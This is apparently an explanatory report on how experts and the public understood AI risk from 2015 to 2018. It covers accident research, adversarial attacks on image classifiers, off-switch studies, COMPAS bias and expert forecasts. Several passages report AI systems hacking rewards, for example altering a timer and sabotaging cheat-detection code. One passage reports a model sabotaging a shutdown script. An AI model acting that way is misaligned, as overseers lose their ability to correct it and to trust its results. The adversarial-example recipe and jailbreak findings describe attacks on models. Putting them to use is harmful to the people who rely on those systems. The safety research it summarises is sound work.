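# Public and Expert Understanding of AI Risk, 2015–2018, and the First Regulatory Responses

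## What did "AI" and "AI risk" mean between 2015 and 2018?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people need intelligence for, such as recognising speech, translating a text or playing chess. Researchers have used the name since the mid-1950s. Between 2015 and 2018, discussion of AI spread from laboratories to newspapers, parliaments and the White House, and people began to speak of "AI risk", meaning the harm that such systems were already doing or might one day do. Neither term had a settled meaning. "AI" could mean software that sorts email or a hypothetical machine more capable than any human, and "AI risk" could mean an unfair refusal of credit or human extinction.

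Officials also struggled to define AI. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the National Science and Technology Council, acknowledged that practitioners shared no single definition. The boundary also kept moving, because people may call a problem AI until somebody solves it and routine data processing afterwards. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence collected dozens of definitions while taking evidence for *AI in the UK* (2018). It adopted one that the British government already used, which defined AI as technologies able to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. The committee added that current systems can usually learn or adapt, an important addition because learning was the part of AI that had changed.

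### How machine learning works

In the 1980s many large companies used expert systems. Programmers sat down with specialists, drew out the rules they worked by and wrote those rules into software. Machine learning means building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The National Science and Technology Council explained the method with the case of an online service that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. In outline:

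1. Engineers collect past log-in attempts, label each one as fraudulent or honest with the benefit of hindsight, and put some of them aside for a later test.
2. They choose a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters. The council compared the parameters to knobs on the front of a box. A model may have many millions of them.
3. They define a score that rises when the model's answers match the labels, and a computer adjusts the parameters to push the score up. This step is called training.
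4. They run the finished model on the examples they put aside, to see whether it also works on cases that played no part in training.

Nobody writes the rule that the third step produces. Engineers can therefore use machine learning where they could not have stated a rule themselves, but the resulting model is opaque. They can read every parameter and still be unable to say in ordinary words why the model flagged one log-in and passed another.

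Deep learning is the kind of machine learning behind most of the excitement of these years. It uses a neural network, a structure of simple units loosely inspired by the brain and arranged in layers. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. Each unit combines several input numbers into one output and passes it to units in the next layer. The Lords committee illustrated this with a photograph of a turtle. The first layer registers the pixel values, the next picks out edges, later layers pick out combinations of edges and then larger features, and the last gives the label "turtle". The idea was decades old, and the committee attributed the rapid progress to more data, more computing power and better training techniques.

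### The ImageNet figures

To show how fast the field was moving, the White House officials wrote that the best error rate in a popular image-recognition contest had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, and that the pace had surprised the experts.

The contest was the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they ran it. Every team received the same 1.2 million or so photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The teams then had to label other photographs whose correct labels the organisers withheld. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error only if the correct one was not among them.

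The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep-learning system in either year. In 2012 one team entered such a system, AlexNet, and won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. In 2014 nearly every entrant used deep learning, and the winning error rate was 6.7%. The organisers changed some categories before 2012, so the earliest figures come from slightly different tests, but they did not change the data after that.

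The 2015 result came from Microsoft. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 3.57% from a combination of networks, the deepest with 152 layers. Before that, adding layers alone had stopped helping. Microsoft's plain 34-layer network made more mistakes than its 18-layer one, even on the photographs used to train it. The researchers then added shortcuts that carry the input of a few layers past them unchanged, so that the layers only have to compute a correction to it. With the shortcuts, the 34-layer network did better than the 18-layer one. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

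White House officials compared these figures with a human error rate of 5%, which comes from one of two people tested by Russakovsky and colleagues. That person practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100 images and got 12% wrong. Many of the first person's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, made different mistakes, failing on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, drawings and toys. On 204 images that both people had labelled, the human error fell to 2.4% when the organisers counted an image as correct if either person had it right, which is lower than the winning figure of 2015.

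The officials were right to say only that machines had surpassed people at "some aspects of image recognition", because the contest measured one skill, under rules that suited a machine with a thousand categories in memory. Researchers still came to treat the contest's error rate as a measure of progress in image classification generally. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that this inference is valid only under certain conditions.

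### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Every system described so far is narrow AI, meaning that it performs one kind of task. An image-labelling network cannot play Go, however accurate it is. General AI, which did not exist, would be a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The National Science and Technology Council saw "a broad chasm" between the two because each narrow application seemed to need its own specially developed methods, so engineers could not reach general AI by broadening a narrow system. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported little to no progress towards general AI. It told its readers that "AI" in its report meant narrow AI unless it said otherwise, a clarification that newspaper readers did not get.

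The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills to scientific creativity and general wisdom. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are much worse than a person at many others, such as holding a conversation.

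People who expected superintelligence to follow quickly after general AI usually relied on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. In a passage that Gizmodo and many others have reprinted, Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. But Good also said the machine would have to be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition people often omit when they quote the passage.

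The argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but it doesn't establish by how much or how fast. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may be gradual rather than explosive. In a footnote, the White House officials called explosive growth far from certain and said that gradual improvement, continuing past the human level, was also plausible.

### Six kinds of harm

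Long-term risk is harm from future general AI or superintelligence, including loss of human control and extinction. Near-term risk is harm from systems already in use or close to it. The distinction is useful but coarse, since near-term risk alone covers at least five problems that have little in common for lawmakers.

Losing control of AI was the fear that sold books. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) introduced readers to Bostrom's best-seller *Superintelligence*, which warned that true AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A law to prevent loss of control could not work like ordinary product law, because there was no product yet to inspect or recall. It would have to apply to developers before they built the machine, for instance by requiring evidence of safety.

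Automated decision systems were already producing biased and opaque decisions. These systems are software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people, such as whether they get bail, credit or a school place. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gave an example, later repeated by the National Science and Technology Council, of a website that trains a model to detect false names. Invented names are often fanciful, so a first name that occurs only once in the data is a good sign of a fake. But if a small ethnic minority has its own first names, many of its members will also have names that occur only once, and the model will reject them. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the data accurately represents the population, and an overall accuracy figure will not reveal it. It would help to have rules that require errors to be measured for each group and give people who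 are rejected a right to a reason and an appeal.

An appeal cannot undo the injury when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Accidents with physical machines happen because a car or robot meets situations on the street that its designers did not foresee in the laboratory. Governments could build on existing regulation to address this risk. The US Department of Transportation already regulated vehicles and was working towards performance-based rules that would permit more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

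AI can cause job losses even when it works as intended. A haulage firm that replaces its drivers with safe self-driving lorries puts them out of work without injuring or discriminating against anyone. White House economists expected the damage to be greatest in lower-paid jobs. Their remedies were retraining and policies to share the gains, which would fall to finance and labour ministries and would barely change the technology.

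Weapons fall under international law, because one country's standards for consumer goods do not bind another country's army. Under a United Nations convention on conventional arms, states had been discussing weapons that act without direct human control since 2014, but they had not agreed on what counted as one. Some governments included remotely piloted drones. The United States objected that a human controls a drone directly. Other governments asked for "meaningful human control", but the phrase had no definition.

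Deliberate misuse differs from all of these because the software does what its user wants. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited a warning that 26 experts had issued in February 2018 about spear phishing, which is fraud by emails tailored to one victim. Such emails took people a lot of work to write, so a program that wrote them could multiply the number of victims. Fraud was already a crime, so a new offence would add little. The committee instead wanted funders of AI research to require applicants to show that they had considered how others might misuse their results.

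### What the machines did, 2016–2018

Public discussion of all this followed a handful of technical events.

| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | A program from DeepMind, Google's London AI company, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul |
| June 2017 | The transformer | Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published "Attention Is All You Need", a paper on a new network design that they tested mainly on translation |
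| December 2017 | AlphaZero | A DeepMind program taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, then beat the chess program Stockfish over 100 games without a loss |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, trained a transformer to predict the next word in several thousand books, then adapted it to other language tasks |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google trained a transformer to fill in missing words and set records on eleven language tests |

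The games made news around the world. Broadcasters showed the Seoul matches live, and anyone could understand that a champion had lost. The transformer was harder to report on, because the paper described how a network should relate the words of a sentence to one another, and the visible result was a better score on translation tests. Ten months after the paper came out, the Lords committee published a short history of AI and a box of common technical terms, and neither mentioned the transformer. The omission is weak evidence by itself, since both were written for beginners, but the committee had questioned 57 witnesses and visited DeepMind, and it still traced the current wave of AI to work on neural networks in the mid-2000s. GPT-1 got almost no attention outside the field. BERT had some newspaper coverage in November 2018, and OpenAI's language models became a general news story only in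 February 2019, when the company announced GPT-2 and held back the full version.

With hindsight, the events that drew less attention mattered more for the question of general AI than the famous ones. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had discussed transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. The council advised the government to watch for milestones like this, and GPT-1 and BERT were early steps towards one. Their developers trained each model once on a large body of ordinary text and could then adapt it to many language tasks with comparatively little extra work. This weakened the council's reason for seeing a chasm between narrow and general AI, which was that every task seemed to need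 its own methods.

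## What had researchers shown about how AI systems fail?

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of ways machine learning systems can cause unintended harm, which they called "accidents". They thought public discussion had focused too much on superintelligence, and they wanted problems that engineers could start experimenting on immediately. Some of those experiments followed within months. Over the same period, journalists and academics measured the errors of systems that courts and companies were already using, so by the end of 2018 government advisers had a good deal of evidence to draw on.

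### Five kinds of accident

Most of the list concerns reinforcement learning, the method AlphaZero used to teach itself chess. The program, usually called an agent, takes actions in a real or simulated environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. At first it acts more or less at random, but training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. Designers control the result mainly through the reward function, the rule that computes the reward, so a mistake in that rule causes mistakes in the agent's behaviour. Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

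Negative side effects happen when the reward function leaves something out. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase if that is the quickest route. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Penalising every change to the room fails too, because the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. DeepMind later included a simple version of this problem in AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small simulated test environments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the agent's task as getting from one place to another without leaving the environment in an irreversible state.

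Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its own camera. If its designer rewards bleach use because good cleaning takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Engineers had seen real cases long before 2016. In one, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

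Scalable oversight is difficult because good supervision takes too much of people's time. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone. Asking the owner would settle any doubtful case, but no owner will answer thousands of questions during training. The robot therefore has to learn from a few answers and many signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt, each of which it could learn to hack.

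Safe exploration matters because an agent learns by trying things, and some of its actions cannot be undone. A robot learning to mop can safely try different strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers had handled such dangers by writing rules for specific cases, such as programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when engineers can list the dangers in advance, which is much harder for an agent that runs a power grid.

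The last problem, distributional shift, arises when conditions differ from those in training. The office robot might encounter a pet for the first time and wash it with soap. Some of the researchers had seen this problem in their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones but still reported high confidence. If a hospital asks doctors to review only the diagnoses to which a system assigns low confidence, they will miss errors of this kind.

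The paper was a research agenda, and most of its examples were hypothetical. Amodei and colleagues called small accidents a concrete threat but found the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge". An adviser could still have used the list to question a developer about a particular product without taking a view on superintelligence.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking, in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People play it to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect racing ability.

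The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each turn to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly, so further training would only have made the agent better at circling. The problem could not be seen in the score, so somebody had to watch the boat to notice it. One video game cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that competent engineers can choose a reasonable-looking measure and get behaviour they never considered. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), mention an earlier program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

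### Learning what people want

If designers cannot write down the right reward function, a program might learn it from their judgements. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested this idea in 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

1. An agent acts in a simulated environment and learns to maximise an estimated reward, which comes from a separate neural network.
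2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The researchers' software adjusts the reward network so that it predicts these choices.

The third process needs a formula that links rewards to choices. Add up the estimated reward over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model then puts the probability that the person prefers the first clip at

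exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though the agent never saw the real reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used about 5,500 comparisons each. The agent beat ordinary training at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In every case, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, in under an hour with 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning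 from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

The method also failed in two ways. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the rallies went on indefinitely. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Drawing lines on the screen to show depth solved that case, but the method still rewarded whatever looked right to the person watching. Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register, in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), that the results were so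 far limited to very simple environments. OpenAI later used a method developed from this one to train ChatGPT.

### The panda and the gibbon

The image-recognition networks of the previous years had a different weakness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for changing a picture so slightly that no person would notice, while a network that had labelled it correctly now got it wrong. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, computes the change η as

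η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters. J is the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The attacker changes the picture to raise the loss, which training had lowered by adjusting the parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel value, the sign function reduces that to plus one or minus one, and ε sets the size of the change.

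The researchers tried this on GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, using a photograph of a panda. They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and many other surveys reprinted both pictures, which look identical.

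Such small changes have a large effect because they add up. A unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results, and the attack chooses the changes so that they all push the sum in the same direction. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changing each by 0.007 can shift the sum by around 1,000 times the average size of the weights. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a company that tested its product by adding random noise to pictures could wrongly conclude that nobody could fool it.

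The method worked on many networks. One that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reported error rates between 63% and 69% on ImageNet photographs. When Goodfellow and colleagues included altered digits in the training data, the error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes stayed high.

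An attacker did not need access to the target network, because a picture that fools one network often fools others. Attacks also worked on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white patches on a real stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. This was strong evidence by the standards of the field, since anybody with a network and a few pictures could repeat the experiments. The experiments also meant that the falling ImageNet error rates, which impressed the White House, gave officials no information about how the same networks would behave if somebody tried to deceive them.

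### Could people switch an agent off?

In 1951 Alan Turing raised the possibility of cutting the power to a troublesome machine. In 2016 two groups asked whether a learning agent would let people do so. Orseau, of DeepMind, and Armstrong, of Oxford, wanted an agent that would not learn to avoid being switched off, which is harder than installing a switch. Newspapers nicknamed their work the "big red button".

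"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outdoors therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go outside and never changed the reward. Similarly, an agent that loses reward whenever somebody interrupts it could learn to disable the button used to stop it.

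Some common learning methods avoid the problem. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next. An interruption changes what the agent actually does next, but not this estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so interruptions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the long run and that a simple change makes Sarsa so as well. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. It also requires interruptions to sometimes fail to take effect during learning, so that the agent can learn what happens when it isn't interrupted.

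Stuart Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley used game theory to study whether a machine would resist being switched off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). They observed that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments. One side held that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. The other replied that almost any goal gives it a reason, or in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

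In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off. It aims to do what is best for that person. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and she knows her own interests, she will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average and is the robot's best option.

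If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, waiting can't improve the result. If the person might press the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should build machines that remain uncertain about their objectives and treat human corrections as evidence about those objectives. They also found that the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and that it can disappear if the person makes poor decisions. For example, a self-driving car should not let a toddler who is riding alone switch it off.

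Both papers proved results about idealised agents, and neither group had a machine that understood what an off switch was. The proofs showed that resistance to shutdown follows from certain assumptions and that designers can remove it by changing those assumptions, which made the subject respectable as mathematics.

### COMPAS

The best-documented harm from a deployed system came from the American courts. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against black defendants, and published its method and data.

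ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. They kept those scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. They had two full years of information for 7,214 people. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because, according to the COMPAS developer's guide, supervision agencies were interested in both.

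| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Not rearrested, but scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, as a share of those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

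Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of bias outright. The company argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for black and white defendants, since roughly six in ten of those who received one were rearrested in either group. It also accused the reporters of ignoring the difference in the two groups' overall rearrest rates. In ProPublica's *Technical response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that they had adjusted for later offending, criminal history, age and gender, and that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. The gap in false alarms widened when only high scores were counted, as the company preferred.

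Outsiders could not settle the matter by reading the formula because Northpointe kept its calculations secret, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported. Even the number of inputs was in dispute. The questionnaire has 137 items, but the company, by then renamed equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that the risk score does not use most of them.

The data also record arrests rather than crimes, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that the reporters had applied the two-year limit only to people who had not been rearrested. This mistake inflated the rearrest rates in the table, and therefore the figures in the last row, but did not affect the false alarm rates on which ProPublica had based its story.

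### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were using different definitions of fairness, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no score could have met both. The proof needs four quantities for each group. The base rate p is the share of people who reoffend. Precision is the share of those flagged as higher risk who go on to reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags by mistake. They always satisfy

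false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a score has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 600 people reoffend. The score flags 65% of them, or 390. Those 390 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 650 people in all, and 260 of them are false alarms. The other 600 people do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 260/600, or about 43%.

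In the second group, 360 people reoffended and 840 did not, a base rate of 30%. The score flags 390 people, of whom 234 reoffended and 156 did not, so the false positive rate is about 19%. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates follows from their base rates alone. Nobody designed the score to treat the groups differently, and race need not be among its inputs. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar result for scores with many levels.

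A designer can equalise the false positive rates, for example by setting a higher threshold for the first group, but then the same label means different levels of risk in the two groups. If the rates were left unequal and courts added a year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk score, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about eleven weeks more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended, based on ProPublica's rates. Chouldechova pointed out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which statistics cannot define. A legislature that wanted fair automated decisions would therefore have to choose a measure or appoint somebody to choose one. The task force New York City created in 2018 under its law on automated decisions would face the same difficulty.

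### Gender Shades

Some disparities involve no such dilemma. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and classified each face by skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use.

| Program | Overall error | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
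|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

As in Hardt's example of the false-name detector, the gap between groups does not show in the overall figures. One reason for the gap may be the data developers used to test their systems. Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the faces in one widely used test set, and 86% in another, had lighter skin.

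Here a company could reduce the errors for one group without making them worse for another. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had cut its error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times, mainly by widening its training data. This was a far easier case for a regulator than COMPAS, because it required only that somebody measure and publish the errors for each group. However, the study covered gender classification, and its figures do not carry over directly to programs that match a face to an identity, the kind police use.

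### What nobody could test

Researchers had nothing comparable to measure for loss of control, because general AI did not exist. The agents that hacked their rewards were playing video games, and the robot in the off-switch game existed only in a mathematical model. The case for long-term risk rested on an argument that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction, and on toy examples of agents pursuing badly chosen goals. The examples made the argument more plausible, but they could not show how likely loss of control was or when it might happen. Still, about half of the machine learning researchers who responded to a 2016 survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

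*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, offered some evidence about how long these failures would be confined to toy examples. It estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. It increased more than 300,000 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017. The capacity of computer chips had historically doubled about every two years. Most of the growth in computation came from developers using more chips for longer, at rising cost, so it could not continue at that rate indefinitely. The amount of computation also does not show what a system can do. Amodei and Hernandez still thought it worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

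Researchers have since seen several of these failures in large language models, the successors of GPT-1. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had hacked its reward in 1–2% of attempts at a set of test tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead altered the timer that measured its speed. In November 2025 Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved worse in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The definition of reward hacking remains unsettled. Laidlaw (2025) opened *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat race and remarked that people still tend to recognise the problem only when they see it.

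Adversarial examples persist as prompts that get a model to break its rules. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported defeating twelve published defences against such prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time.

The evidence on shutdown is more contested. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, told the AI model o3 to allow itself to be shut down while it worked on mathematics problems, and in 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged the shutdown script. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clearer instructions that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. They concluded that the model had been trying to complete its task under conflicting orders and had shown no drive to preserve itself.

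## When did AI researchers expect human-level AI, and how dangerous did they think it was?

Predictions of when general AI might arrive were based on opinion. Five surveys between 2012 and 2018 collected AI researchers' estimates, and most of the resulting dates for a 50% chance of something like human-level AI fell between 2040 and the late 2060s. Researchers generally expected it to do more good than harm, but the typical respondent did not rule out a catastrophe.

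### Five surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" because these were already associated with particular schools of thought.

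Later surveys did not always keep the term or its definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used a far more demanding definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) returned to the original definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) avoided the term and asked what share of paid human tasks AI systems could do. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, asked about superintelligence.

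| Survey | Replies | What had to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Machines do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 of 193 (41%) | Superintelligence | No single date: 7.5% said in 10–25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
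| Walsh, January–February 2017 | 200 AI and 101 robotics experts; no response rate given | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, summer 2018 | 164 of 406 (40%) | AI systems together do 90%, or 99%, of paid tasks as well as a typical person | 2043 (90%), 2068 (99%) |

Müller and Bostrom's date is early partly because of the people they surveyed. Only 29 of their 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and those 29 gave a median of 2050. The largest group, 72 people, had attended Oxford conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and they gave a median of 2040. The response rate was 65% among conference attendees, compared with 10% among members of a Greek AI association.

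To find out whether leading researchers were more cautious, Etzioni polled Fellows of the main American AI association. None expected superintelligence within ten years. But the survey offered only four answers, and someone who chose "more than 25 years" could have expected it in 2042 or in 2500.

Walsh also surveyed 548 readers of the news site The Conversation, who followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program. Their median date for HLMI was 2039, more than twenty years before the experts' and almost the same as the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Out of 70 occupations, the average reader thought automation put 37 at risk within two decades, while the average AI expert chose 31 and the average robotics expert 29.

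Walsh asked when AI would match a typical person in most professions, an easier goal than the one in Grace and colleagues' survey, which covered every task. Grace and colleagues nevertheless called the two questions almost identical, and cited Walsh's results as a sign that experts outside machine learning agreed with their own respondents. Researchers predicted that the harder goal would be reached about as early as the easier one, which suggests that many of them responded to the general idea of human-level AI and gave little weight to the definition.

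### Why the same survey gave 45 years and 122 years

The figure of 2061 does not come from any one person. Grace and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. Each respondent gave three points on a timeline. Some named the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance of HLMI by three fixed dates.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and rises from 0% towards 100% as the years pass.
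3. For every future year they averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast of n people is F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
4. They read off the year in which F(t) reached 50%, which was 45 years after the survey. It reached 10% after nine years, in 2025.

Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The combined forecast is the average, 50%, although only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then. Averaging also gives a minority who expect early dates a strong influence on the early part of the curve. For the automation of all jobs, the median respondent thought it would take 50 years for the chance to reach 10%, while the combined forecast reached 10% after 20 years.

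A smaller group of respondents instead forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. A machine that beats workers at every task can also do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the combined forecast for full automation was 122 years, 77 years longer than for HLMI.

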